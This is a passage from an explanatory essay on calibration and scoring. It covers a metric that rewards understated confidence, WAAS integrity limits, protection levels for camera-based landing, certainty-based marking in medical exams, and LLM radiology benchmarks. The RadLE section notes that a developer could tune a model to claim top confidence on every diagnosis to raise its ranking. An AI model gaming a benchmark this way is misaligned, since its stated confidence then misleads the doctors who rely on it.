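It also makes the verdicts hard to interpret. After recalibration, the VGG-19 network on ImageNet had a worse ECE (0.076, up from 0.027), and its ECD barely changed. The network went from failing to passing mainly because its threshold nearly doubled. Its probabilities had become under-confident, so the verdict may be right by the paper's standard. But a tester using the general definition could have seen the change directly in the score.

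### Why the ECD is a poor target for training

A model that outputs 0.5 for every case has an ECD of 0, so it passes the test as safe. But if the runway is clear on 99% of approaches, the model is badly calibrated (its ECE is 0.49) and gives the controller no information. Sumler and colleagues accept this, so they define a pass as safe calibration rather than perfect calibration. They suggest looking at the individual bins to distinguish a calibrated model from an uncertain one. Accuracy or log loss would also immediately reveal the problem.

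The problem becomes more serious if engineers train a model on the ECD, which Sumler and colleagues propose as future work. Training pushes a score as low as it will go, and the lowest ECD does not belong to the honest report. If the true probability is 0.8, the expected ECD of a report p is

(p − 0.8) × log(p / (1 − p)).

An honest report of 0.8 scores 0, while a report of 0.655 scores −0.093, the minimum. A model scores better by understating its confidence, so the ECD is not a proper scoring rule.

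| True probability | Report with the lowest expected ECD |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.655 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.78 |

A model trained to minimise the ECD would never report a confidence above about 78%, even when it could not be wrong. If the break-even confidence were 90%, it would abstain on every case.

Adding the ECD to log loss in equal parts reduces the distortion but does not remove it. When the true probability is 0.8, the best report is then about 0.71. Training to bring the expected ECD to zero, rather than to minimise it, has a different problem, because reporting the true probability and reporting 0.5 both give an expected score of zero. An engineer who wants training to penalise confident errors heavily without rewarding underconfidence can use log loss alone and keep the ECD for testing the finished model.

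## Satellite navigation for aircraft: misleading positions and withheld ones

Aviation regulators limit how often a satellite navigation receiver may show a badly wrong position without a warning, and engineers then try to offer guidance on as many approaches as they can within that limit. A receiver cannot make up for exceeding the limit by showing good positions at other times, whereas log loss lets a system offset the penalty for a confident error with enough good answers.

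### How an aircraft gets a position and a bound on its error

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Satellite clocks drift, satellites stray from their predicted orbits, and the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper atmosphere) delays the signals by varying amounts. An aircraft descending through cloud needs a more accurate height than GPS alone provides, and its pilot needs to know when that height is unreliable.

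Satellite-based augmentation systems supply both. The American one is the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned in 2003. The US government's *Global Positioning System Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) Performance Standard* (2008) describes how it works:

1. Thirty-eight ground stations at precisely surveyed positions receive the GPS signals.
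2. Computers at a master station calculate corrections for the clocks, orbits and ionosphere, and an error bound for each correction.
3. Satellites in geostationary orbit broadcast the corrections and bounds to aircraft.
4. The receiver in the aircraft corrects its position and combines the bounds, with allowances for the lower atmosphere and its own errors, into two protection levels, one horizontal and one vertical.

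A protection level is a distance that the true error should almost never exceed. If the vertical protection level is 20 m, the aircraft should be within 20 m of its calculated height. Each type of approach has fixed alert limits, the largest errors it can tolerate. When a protection level exceeds its alert limit, the receiver alerts the pilot that the approach is not available.

The receiver has no way of measuring its true error, so this decision depends entirely on the bound. With a vertical alert limit of 35 m, there are four possible results:

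| Vertical protection level | True vertical error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 3 m | Usable position |
| 42 m | 3 m | Position withheld, although it was accurate |
| 42 m | 50 m | Position withheld, and it was bad |
| 20 m | 28 m | Misleading position, with no warning |

The last row is the satellite navigation equivalent of a confident error. The WAAS standard calls this hazardously misleading information (HMI) and defines it as a position error that exceeds the protection level, without a warning to the pilot, for longer than the time-to-alert, which is 6.2 seconds for the approaches discussed here. An error of 28 m counts under this definition even though it is within the 35 m alert limit. The standard's glossary defines HMI more narrowly, based on the error the user can tolerate, and would probably exclude this case.

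When the receiver withholds vertical guidance, it can often still offer lateral guidance, which has a horizontal alert limit of 556 m instead of 40 m. The pilot must then stay higher until the runway is in sight. If the pilot never sees the runway, they fly a missed approach, climbing away along a published route that avoids obstacles, and try again or go to another airport.

### Three requirements for one approach

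The most demanding approach that WAAS supports is called LPV-200. It guides an aircraft sideways and vertically down to 200 feet above the touchdown point. The WAAS standard sets three separate requirements for it, each with its own exposure time:

| Requirement | What it limits | Figure | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Chance of HMI | At most 2 × 10⁻⁷ | One approach of 150 seconds |
| Continuity | Chance of losing the service once it is in use | At most 8 × 10⁻⁶ | Any 15 seconds |
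| Availability | Share of time that the service is usable | At least 0.99 | Long-run average |

The standard prints continuity as "1–8 × 10⁻⁶", which looks like a range but means one minus 8 × 10⁻⁶. Its requirements table gives integrity as 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, but the text elsewhere equates "extremely remote" with 1 × 10⁻⁷. The availability figure is for the 48 contiguous states. The "40-60%" beside it is apparently the share of that area where the requirement applies.

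The signal requirements also leave out failures of the equipment in the cockpit. They assume a receiver with no faults, as the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines explains in its text of the international rules (CAAP, 2023).

The limits can be compared only over the same exposure, such as a single approach. An approach contains ten 15-second periods, so the continuity limit is about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, or 1 approach in 12,500. If aircraft begin their approaches at random times, the availability limit allows 1 in 100 to find the service unusable, and the integrity limit allows 1 in 5 million to receive a misleading position. The requirements therefore allow 50,000 approaches without usable service for every approach with a misleading position.

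The requirements are also much stricter about late abstentions than early ones. They allow guidance to be missing at the start of 1 approach in 100, but to disappear partway through only about 1 in 12,500. A pilot who learns before descending that LPV-200 is unavailable can plan around it, but one who loses it close to the ground has to react at once. Scoring schemes for classifiers usually apply the same penalty to every abstention.

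### A ceiling instead of a penalty

Suppose engineers propose two designs. Design A offers guidance on 90% of approaches and gives a misleading position on 1 in 10 million. Design B offers guidance on all approaches and gives a misleading position on 5 in 10 million. If a good position scores +1, a withheld one 0 and a misleading one −100,000, B averages about 0.95 points per approach and A about 0.89. B scores higher because its extra availability adds 0.10 points per approach, while its extra errors subtract 0.04.

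Under a ceiling of 2 in 10 million, B is unacceptable however much guidance it offers. Availability matters only when choosing between designs that pass. The scorer could get the same result with a penalty above 250,000, but would have to know how both designs perform to find that number, whereas a regulator can set a ceiling before anyone has built a design.

A limit on the rate of misleading positions gives designers no reason to reduce the rate further once they meet it. A design that gives misleading positions on 1.9 in 10 million approaches passes, as does one that gives them on 1 in a billion, and the first is preferred if it withholds fewer positions.

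An average rate could also hide dangerous conditions. If satellites were well placed 99% of the time and never produced a misleading position then, the rate during the other 1% could reach 2 in 100,000 without pushing the average above the ceiling. The safety analysis described in a National Academies account of the lessons from WAAS avoids this problem because it must cover every satellite arrangement that the operation allows, including those with missing satellites.

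Once the system is running, the FAA plots the measured errors at its ground stations against the protection levels. If a single error exceeds its bound, the WAAS standard requires an investigation, even if thousands of other positions that day were accurate. The investigation may lead to a change in the system.

### What happens when engineers widen the bound

Suppose the vertical error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation that depends on where the satellites are. The standard deviation is 4 m on 80% of approaches, 6 m on 15% and 8 m on 5%. The receiver multiplies it by a fixed number to get the protection level, and the alert limit is 35 m. For simplicity, each approach has one error.

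| Multiplier | Protection levels | Approaches with guidance | Chance that the error exceeds the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16, 24 and 32 m | 100% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 5 | 20, 30 and 40 m | 95% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 5.33 | 21, 32 and 43 m | 95% | 1 in 10 million |
| 6 | 24, 36 and 48 m | 80% | 1 in 500 million |

Multipliers of 4 and 5 exceed the ceiling of 1 in 5 million. Of the two that meet it, 5.33 is the better choice because it withholds fewer approaches. It still falls short of the 99% availability requirement, and any multiplier small enough to restore the missing 5% would exceed the ceiling. The engineers need better measurements, which reduce the standard deviation.

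The calculation also shows how much overconfidence increases the risk. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, a bound of 5.33 stated standard deviations is only 2.67 true ones, and the chance that the error exceeds it rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 130. Unlike an overconfident tracking filter, which discards useful readings, an overconfident navigation system indicates to the pilot that the approach is safe.

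Real bounds can widen far more than in the example. On a day in April 2026, the vertical protection level of India's augmentation system, GAGAN, rose above 150 m in disturbed conditions and peaked near 200 m, according to an analysis in the trade magazine Coordinates (2026). With an alert limit of 35 or 50 m, a receiver would withhold vertical guidance throughout such a peak, even if its position was accurate.

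### Justifying the bound

Engineers start with threat models, which describe the events that could produce a misleading position, such as a satellite clock fault or a sharp local change in the ionosphere. According to the National Academies account, these models were the most important lesson of WAAS and what the programme most lacked at first. Engineers then work out the largest error each threat could cause before the ground stations detect it, and the broadcast bound has to cover that error.

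They also broadcast much larger standard deviations than the measured errors suggest. The WAAS standard gives a typical vertical error of 1.6 m or less 95% of the time, which means a standard deviation of about 0.8 m if the errors are normally distributed. It also gives vertical protection levels of 16 to 28 m. If those are 5.33 standard deviations, the implied standard deviation is 3 to 5 m, roughly four to six times the measured one. A tracking engineer would calculate an average NEES between 0.02 and 0.07 and call the system badly under-confident.

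The measured errors support some of this caution. The largest vertical error at each of 24 ground stations ranged from 5.4 m to 11.6 m. The normal curve that fits the middle of the error distribution has a standard deviation of 0.8 m. An 11.6 m error is 14 standard deviations from the centre of that curve and would almost never occur if errors followed it. The real distribution has much fatter tails, so a bound based on everyday accuracy would be far too narrow.

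Monitoring is the third safeguard. A separate safety computer at each master station checks the corrections before broadcast, and the system must warn aircraft about a faulty satellite within 6.2 seconds.

This caution reduces availability. The standard states that the vertical error had never exceeded 12 m in service (a histogram shows larger values, which analysts later judged invalid). If engineers had set the protection level from that record, LPV-200 would always have been available. In 2008 it was available over about 90% of the contiguous United States. According to the standard, the statistics also suggest that aircraft could safely land themselves using WAAS, but past errors are not a sufficient basis for approval.

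### Why nobody can prove the rate by counting

According to GPS World, testers can observe a 95% error bound with hundreds or thousands of independent samples, but a rate of 10⁻⁷ per 150 seconds means about one event in 47.5 years. At the LPV-200 ceiling of 2 × 10⁻⁷, one event occurs about every 24 years on average.

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the ceiling, testers would need about 15 million independent approaches without a failure. At one station, that would take 71 years of continuous measurement. With 38 stations it would take less than two years if their errors were independent, but the stations share satellites and master-station software, and one ionospheric storm can affect many of them at once. The worst storms are also rare, so even decades of data may contain few of them.

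A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The magazine Flying reports that WAAS has had no recorded HMI events since its public release. At a single site, the 22 years after 2003 contain about 4.6 million periods of 150 seconds, and a system operating exactly at the ceiling would have a nearly 40% chance of having no events in that time. The full network provides more evidence, but it is hard to say how much more.

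Europe's augmentation service handles the problem partly by extrapolation. An annex to the July 2026 performance report from EGNOS (2026) extends the histogram of vertical errors at each station to a probability of 10⁻⁷ per 150 seconds. This uses all the data instead of just the failures, but the result depends on the shape analysts assume for the part of the curve beyond the data.

### Recent performance

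The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) covers October to December 2025. Each range below runs from the lowest site value to the highest.

| Measure | Contiguous states | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical error, 95th percentile | 0.84–1.69 m | 1.22–1.96 m |
| Vertical protection level, 99th percentile | 20.4–31.1 m | 24.1–33.7 m |
| LPV-200 availability | 99.46–100% | 98.93–99.50% |

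Every site in the contiguous states exceeded the 99% availability requirement, even with protection levels at least twelve times the 95% error. The lowest availability among them was at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which the FAA attributes to the receiver at the test site, not to the WAAS signal. Availability at Barrow, in northern Alaska, was slightly below 99%, but the 2008 standard set no LPV-200 requirement for Alaska.

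### Protection levels for a neural network

Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to aircraft that find the runway with a camera. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, train a neural network to locate the corners of the runway in an image and to state a standard deviation for each coordinate. A second program then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from the corners. The training uses log loss, so the network is penalised for stating too small an uncertainty. (As printed, the formula gives double weight to the term that charges for large uncertainties, and a network trained on it would report half the true variance. The paper reports good calibration, so this is probably a misprint.)

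The network can still be confidently wrong about novel images, so Valentin and colleagues add receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a check from satellite navigation. A GPS receiver needs four satellites to find its position and the time, so a fifth lets it test whether the measurements agree. Four runway corners allow the same kind of test because they provide eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If no viewpoint puts the corners close to where the network placed them, the system rejects the image.

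A fault can pass this test and still shift the position, so *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates a protection level that allows for such faults. One part of this bound covers ordinary noise and is a multiple of the stated standard deviation. The other covers the worst error that a misplaced corner could cause with a realistic chance of passing the test.

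They test the method in simulation, with a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide and a typical error of one pixel in each coordinate. At 2 km from the runway, the protection level is more than 700 m along the direction of flight, and between 24 and 52 m sideways and vertically. If other instruments supply the aircraft's orientation, the levels at 2 km fall to below 140 m along the direction of flight, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m vertically. At 1 km, increasing the number of reference points from 4 to 30 reduces the level along the direction of flight from over 400 m to below 26 m.

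These bounds depend on two numbers that nobody has yet established for a real network. The first is the pixel error. Bruvik and colleagues prove that the protection level is proportional to this error, so an estimate of half the true error also halves the protection level, and the system will accept positions it should withhold.

The second is how often the network badly misplaces a corner. Engineers have historical fault records for satellites, but Bruvik and colleagues point out that no calibrated equivalent exists for neural networks. They assume 1 fault per corner in 10,000 and set a total integrity budget of 1 in 100,000, half of it for faults. With four corners, the check can miss up to 1.25% of faults without exceeding that half. If the true rate were 1 in 100 per corner, the same check could let through 5 harmful faults in 10,000 images, 50 times the whole budget. The budget is already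 50 times looser than the LPV-200 ceiling, and it has no stated exposure time, although a 150-second approach would involve many images.

The calculation also assumes that corners fail independently. A network that mistook a parallel taxiway for the runway could shift all four corners together, and they might still fit a plausible view. With only four corners, the method can't check for more than one fault at a time.

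### What an image classifier has to work with

Errors are harder to model and detect in a camera system that labels a runway "clear" or "blocked" than in satellite navigation. They do not come from a few well-understood physical sources, so engineers have no equivalent of the models for satellite clocks and orbits. A single label also cannot be checked for consistency in the way that redundant satellite signals can. A second camera would help, but fog could mislead both. The classifier also has no network of stations to compare its answers with the truth every second.

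Classifiers also have no natural equivalent of a protection level that gradually widens, because a label is either right or wrong, whereas a height can be wrong by 3 m or 30 m. A classifier with many categories can widen its answer by listing several possible labels, but with only two categories, answering "clear or blocked" is the same as abstaining.

A ceiling on confident errors is worth having for the runway camera because it can fall back on the controller, although a car in traffic may have no such fallback. But no supplier could demonstrate, by analysis or by counting, that the camera gives fewer than one false "clear" in 5 million landings. A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 can be tested with about 3,000 independent "clear" answers without an error, provided that the test includes as much fog, darkness and unfamiliar equipment as the camera will meet in service.

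## Marking doctors and diagnostic AI on how sure they are

An examination with 250 questions is far too short to show that a candidate makes fewer than one confident error in 1,000 answers, so examiners who want to discourage such errors do it through marks instead of setting a maximum error rate. Since the 1990s, medical schools in London have asked students to state how sure they are of each answer, and have deducted marks for confident mistakes. In July 2026, a research group in India applied a similar idea to AI systems that diagnose from medical scans, in a test called RadLE 2.0. Students in London get the highest marks on average by reporting their certainty honestly, whereas AI systems score highest on RadLE 2.0, as the project's lead author describes the marking, by claiming full confidence whenever they are more likely to be right than wrong.

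### Three levels of certainty

Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London (UCL), developed the London scheme, now called certainty-based marking. UCL introduced it in 1994, according to his chapter *Confidence Based Marking*. *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College* (Gardner-Medwin and Curtin, 2006) describes how the scheme began as a project of several physiology departments and spread to other parts of the medical curriculum.

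Confidence-based marking was meant to change how students study. Gardner-Medwin (2005), in *Confidence-Based Marking*, argues that able students can do well with little thought because their first answer is usually right. Ordinary marking gives them no reason to check it.

Under the scheme, students choose an answer and then one of three levels of certainty. The online teaching platform Moodle offers the same marks, and Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* lists them with the probabilities at which each level is appropriate:

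| Level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Use when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | above 80% |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | – |

The switching points follow from the marks. If the probability of being right is p, the expected marks are:

- Level 1: p
- Level 2: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2
- Level 3: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6

Level 2 is better than level 1 when 4p − 2 > p, which means p > 2/3. Level 3 is better than level 2 when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, which means p > 4/5.

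| Chance of being right | Expected mark at level 1 | At level 2 | At level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.10 |

A student who is 60% sure of an answer would gain 0.6 marks on average by choosing level 1, but lose 0.6 by choosing level 3. A student who is 90% sure gives up an expected 1.2 marks by choosing level 1 instead of level 3. Gardner-Medwin calls the scheme proper in the paper that introduced it, *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* (1995), because students can never expect to gain by overstating or understating their confidence.

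The marking scheme is not strictly proper, because level 3 covers everything from 80% to complete certainty. It is good enough for teaching, but a hospital could not use it to tell which of two systems is more dangerous when reporting near-certainty.

### Why the penalty must grow faster than the reward

Choosing level 2 instead of level 1 gains one extra mark if the answer is right and loses two if it is wrong, so it is worthwhile only when the odds of being right are better than 2 to 1. Choosing level 3 instead of level 2 gains one more mark but risks losing four more, so the odds must be better than 4 to 1. Level 2 is therefore the best choice for a student whose odds of being right are between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

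If an examiner softened the penalties to 0, −2 and −4, each step up a level would risk two marks to gain one, and would be worthwhile only above 67% confidence. A student should then switch straight from level 1 to level 3 at that point, and level 2 would never be the single best choice. Penalties of 0, −2 and −3 would be worse, because the step from level 2 to level 3 would be a better bet than the step from level 1 to level 2, making level 3 the best choice for anyone more than 60% sure.

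If rewards rise in equal steps, the penalties must therefore rise in increasingly large ones. Log loss follows the same pattern but has no upper limit, whereas the London penalties stop at −6, so one disastrous answer cannot outweigh a whole examination.

The scheme gives students no reason to leave a question blank, because a wrong answer at level 1 scores 0, the same as no answer. On a true/false question, a student with no idea averages half a mark by guessing at level 1. Guessing does little harm in an examination because nobody acts on the answer. A diagnostic program that guessed would give a doctor or patient a diagnosis they might act on, even if the program marked it as low confidence.

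### Whether the marks measure knowledge better

In *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, Gardner-Medwin (2006) examined 17 UCL medical exams that counted towards students' results, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. He claims that certainty-based marks are statistically more reliable than conventional scores, meaning that they rank the same students more consistently, and that chance affects them less.

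A calculation shows where such an improvement could come from. Suppose a student answers 250 true/false questions, knowing 150 of the answers and guessing the other 100. The number of right answers will average 200, with a standard deviation of 5 due to luck in the guesses. Learning one more answer raises the average by only 0.5, because the student would have guessed it correctly half the time anyway. One standard deviation of luck is therefore worth as much as knowing ten more answers.

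Under the London marks, guesses are entered at level 1, and luck still has a standard deviation of 5 marks. But learning one more answer now raises the expected mark for that question from 0.5 to 3, so 5 marks of luck are worth only two learned answers.

The advantage of the London marks depends on confident answers being right nearly every time. Each error at level 3 lowers the total by nine marks compared with a right answer, so a few errors add a lot of luck to the result. If each of the student's 150 confident answers has only a 90% chance of being right, luck typically shifts the total by the equivalent of about 16 such answers when the examiner counts right answers, and about 21 under the London marks. At 95%, the two methods are about equal.

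The marks can therefore be more or less reliable than a simple count, and only examination results can show which. Gardner-Medwin's examinations are large enough to provide good evidence. But he invented and promoted the scheme, so confirmation by examiners with no stake in it would be stronger evidence.

The totals also look discouraging. In *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*, Gardner-Medwin notes that average marks, as a fraction of the maximum, are lower than the percentage of right answers, which causes problems with how students see their results. A student who is right on 75% of questions and correctly chooses level 2 every time averages 1 out of 3, or 33%. In his chapter, he calls it a puzzle that students readily embrace the method while teachers hardly use it. Part of the reason may be that the results need explaining to students, parents and examination boards.

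### How well doctors judge their own certainty

Moodle's guide avoids words such as "sure" and "very sure" because they mean different things to different people. Radiologists often use such words in their reports. MIT Jameel Clinic's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports* describes research that compared the words with how often the disease was present. Radiologists tended to be overconfident when they wrote "very likely" and underconfident when they used words like "possibly".

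Doctors can also be badly overconfident on difficult cases. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, reports a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals diagnosed about 37% of hard X-rays correctly but remained very confident. Answers with that accuracy would average −2.7 marks at level 3 of the London scheme and +0.37 at level 1.

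Some of this gap may come from how researchers choose hard cases. If they pick cases because doctors usually get them wrong, even perfectly calibrated doctors will look overconfident on those cases. The 37% figure is therefore a reason for caution about hard X-rays, but it doesn't measure how well the same doctors judge their certainty in routine work.

Supporters of the London scheme hope that practice improves students' judgement. Imperial College London built *Self-tests with certainty-based-marking in early years of medical course* for its first- and second-year students, who can learn how heavily a confident mistake is penalised before their marks count. Rising marks on these tests would not prove that students had become better calibrated, because they are also learning more medicine. A good study would compare how often students are right at each level of certainty at the start and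 end of a course, using new questions, and include a group who practised with ordinary marking.

Schoendorfer and Emmett (2012) instead asked medical students at the University of Queensland whether they thought the scheme helped them learn. Students' approval matters for adopting the scheme, but they may not notice whether their calibration has changed.

### Penalties and the willingness to take risks

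An old objection to negative marking is that it measures willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. Suppose two candidates each know enough to have a 40% chance of getting each of 40 questions right, and the examiner awards 3 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a blank. A bold candidate who answers all 40 gains 24 points on average, while a cautious one who leaves them blank gains none, although both know the same amount.

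In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), Katherine Baldiga tested whether men and women differ in how readily they guess, using practice questions for an American university entrance test. Everyone answered every question when errors carried no penalty, but when a wrong answer lost a fraction of a mark, women left more questions blank than men who knew as much. Differences in risk tolerance explained less than half of the gap.

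Some large exams have since dropped the penalty. The College Board removed the quarter-mark deduction from the SAT, the main American entrance test, in 2016 to encourage students to give their best answer to every question. Chile removed the penalty from its university entrance exam at about the same time. Coffman and Klinowski found that the Chilean change reduced the gender gap in skipped questions by about 70% (*The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores*, 2020).

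The London scheme partly addresses the objection, because level 1 has no penalty and nobody needs to leave a question blank. But a student who knows every answer and always chooses level 1 out of caution receives a third of the maximum, which could be a heavier loss than under ordinary negative marking.

Another reply is that a long examination removes most of the risk. If a student gives 100 answers, each with a 90% chance of being right, they earn an average of 210 marks at level 3, with a standard deviation of 27, and 90 marks at level 1, with a standard deviation of 3. Even an unlucky score at level 3, two standard deviations below average, is 156 marks, well above a lucky score at level 1. Students can discover this by practising with the marks, but when they first meet them they see only the −6.

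It is also reasonable to expect a future doctor to know when to trust a sound judgement, because needless doubt leads to needless tests. This justifies marking calibration, but a student's willingness to bet marks in an exam may be a poor guide to how they behave with a patient. An examiner who wants to reduce the effect of boldness can report knowledge and calibration as separate results.

Competition for places creates a further problem. Under a proper scoring rule, candidates maximise their expected mark by reporting their confidence honestly. But a candidate who needs an unusually good result to get a post may do better by gambling, because missing the cut-off by 30 marks is no worse than missing it by 3.

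### When the penalty is too small to matter

Spain's exam for specialist medical training, the MIR, uses the 3, −1 and 0 points of the example above, and candidates choose their hospital and specialty in order of rank. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 1,552 questions from eight years of the exam. All four are open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

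The break-even confidence is 25%, the success rate of a random guess among four options, so the penalty only removes the expected gain from random guessing. The penalty is the same for hesitant and confident errors.

The experiment tested whether the models, which were not told the marking rule, could gain by leaving questions blank. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options, then checked how often answers with similar confidence had been right in the other seven examinations. They needed this step because the largest of four probabilities that add up to 1 cannot be below 25%, so a model relying on its raw confidence would always have answered.

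The models always scored best by answering every question, because even their least confident answers were right more than 25% of the time. With that policy, the three larger models would have ranked among roughly the top 600 to 3,000 candidates.

Comparing two of the models shows how little the examination rewards calibration. Gemma-3-27B is a general model, and MedGemma-27B is the same model with extra medical training. The medical version was less overconfident but less accurate, and no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. It scored 125.5 net marks per examination, against 131.3 for the general version, so a hospital that chose by examination mark would pick the more overconfident model.

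A larger penalty for wrong answers would make it worthwhile to express doubt. If a right answer earns 3 points, a penalty of 3 would raise the break-even confidence to 50%, and a penalty of 12 would raise it to 80%. But no penalty on the final answer would catch every error, because between 13% and 38% of the models' correct answers came with a clinically unsound reason for rejecting another option. The models' confidence did not indicate which answers had this problem.

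### From counting diagnoses to RadLE 2.0

The first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) also had no penalty for confident errors. It tested AI models on 50 difficult scans. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model, 30%.

Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that a new Google model scored 51%. They called its improvement over the trainees significant, but the difference is three marks out of 50. When they ran the model three more times through another interface, it scored between 26 and 30 marks, so its lead over the trainees is smaller than the variation between its own attempts. Its lead over GPT-5, which scored 15, is much clearer.

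Suvrankar Datta, the radiologist who leads the project, told the medical broadcaster ReachMD that models confidently give a diagnosis even when they do not know it, whereas a doctor who is unsure can consult colleagues or textbooks. The second version therefore lets models and radiologists answer "I don't know", and asks them to rate their confidence from 0 to 4 with every diagnosis.

The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports the results for 200 cases and 16 models. On the main score, which combines accuracy and confidence, the radiologists reached 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model 758. A different model led on each of the three measures:

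| Measure | Best model |
|---|---|
| Share of all cases diagnosed correctly | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Confidence-weighted score | Claude Fable 5 |
| Knowing when to hand a case to a radiologist | Muse Spark 1.1 |

On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. On the confidence-weighted score, the best model was 231 points behind them.

The ranking can change for the same reason as with the two runway systems that differed in coverage. A model that answers every case can score lower than one that leaves some unanswered, even if it gets more right, because each wrong answer cancels a right one given at the same confidence.

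According to The Decoder, the research team found that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. This was especially true of open models and medical models, which attempted nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with medium or high confidence.

### Why the middle of the RadLE scale is never worth using

Datta's description of the rule is short. A right answer gains as many points as its confidence level, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the level is c and the probability of being right is p, the expected score is

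cp − c(1 − p) = c(2p − 1).

When p is above 50%, the bracket is positive and the expected score is highest at c = 4. When p is below 50%, the bracket is negative and the expected score is highest at c = 0, or "I don't know". At exactly 50%, every level has an expected score of 0. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are therefore never better than every other level.

| Chance of being right | Expected points at level 1 | At level 2 | At level 3 | At level 4 |
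|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

A radiologist who is 60% sure and honestly chooses level 1 expects 0.2 points, while one who is equally unsure but claims complete confidence expects 0.8. Under the London marks, the same exaggeration would change an expected +0.6 into −0.6. The RadLE scale rewards exaggeration because each step up adds one point to both the possible gain and the possible loss, so all four steps raise the expected score whenever the probability of being right is above 50%. In effect, the five levels are equivalent to a flat penalty of k = 1 with the option to abstain.

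Honest reporting can lose a doctor many points. Suppose a radiologist has 50 cases at each of four probabilities of being right (60%, 70%, 80% and 95%) and assigns them levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The radiologist's expected total is 320 points. A colleague with the same knowledge who always chooses level 4 has an expected total of 420.

Under the rule as Datta states it, the maximum score for 200 cases is 800 points, but The Decoder gives a maximum of 2,000. Multiplying every score by 2.5 would reconcile the two without changing the ranking. If the scores were scaled this way, the colleague's advantage would be 250 points, slightly more than the difference between the radiologists and the best model in the real test. Differences in how people and models use the scale could therefore affect the results about as much as differences in what they know.

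This flaw probably did not produce the radiologists' lead. The Decoder reports that several leading commercial models made many highly confident misdiagnoses, which lose points under any sensible rule. If the radiologists used the middle levels more than the models did, the rule also took points away from them. But the team plans to keep adding new models to the results, and a developer seeking a higher ranking could tune a model to claim level 4 for every diagnosis it considered more than 50% likely. This would raise the model's score but make its stated confidence less useful to a doctor.

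### The same models under two sets of marks

The two schemes treat an overconfident system differently, as data from another test show. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports how well several models distinguish 432 X-rays that show a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, from 432 that do not. The last two columns below give the average mark each model would receive if it assigned the highest confidence level to every answer.

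| Model | Average confidence | Share right | London mark (maximum 3) | RadLE mark (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 97.6% | 50.0% | −1.50 | 0 |
| MedGemma | 99.2% | 66.3% | −0.03 | 1.30 |
| Lingshu | 84.1% | 76.7% | 0.90 | 2.14 |

Qwen missed all 432 collapsed lungs and was right on half the images only because the other half were normal. Under the RadLE rule, it would score 0, the same as a program that answered "I don't know" every time, although that program would have sent every patient to a radiologist. Under the London marks, Qwen scores well below zero. MedGemma was right on two-thirds of the images, but its reported confidence was near-certain, so it scores zero under the London marks. It would score about a third of the maximum under RadLE.

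A confidence scale also needs levels that people and models use in the same way. In Datta's description of the RadLE scale, 4 means very confident and 0 means guessing. The levels have no stated probabilities like the 67% and 80% in the London scheme, so nobody can check whether an answer at level 3 was calibrated.

Language models may rarely use the lower confidence levels. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) describes models that checked cancer scan reports for mistakes and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They mostly answered 5. The instruction to act as a radiologist was one possible cause, but they still mostly answered 5 without it.

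Readers may not catch the resulting errors. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study of chest imaging in which better explanations from a language model made readers less likely to reject its correct suggestions, but more likely to accept its wrong ones. More expert readers accepted fewer of the wrong suggestions. The first premise of the case for penalising confident errors is that nobody checks a confident answer before acting on it. This is probably true more often for patients than for hospitals, because a patient who sends a scan to a chatbot has no expertise in reading it.

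### Marks that would make all five levels useful

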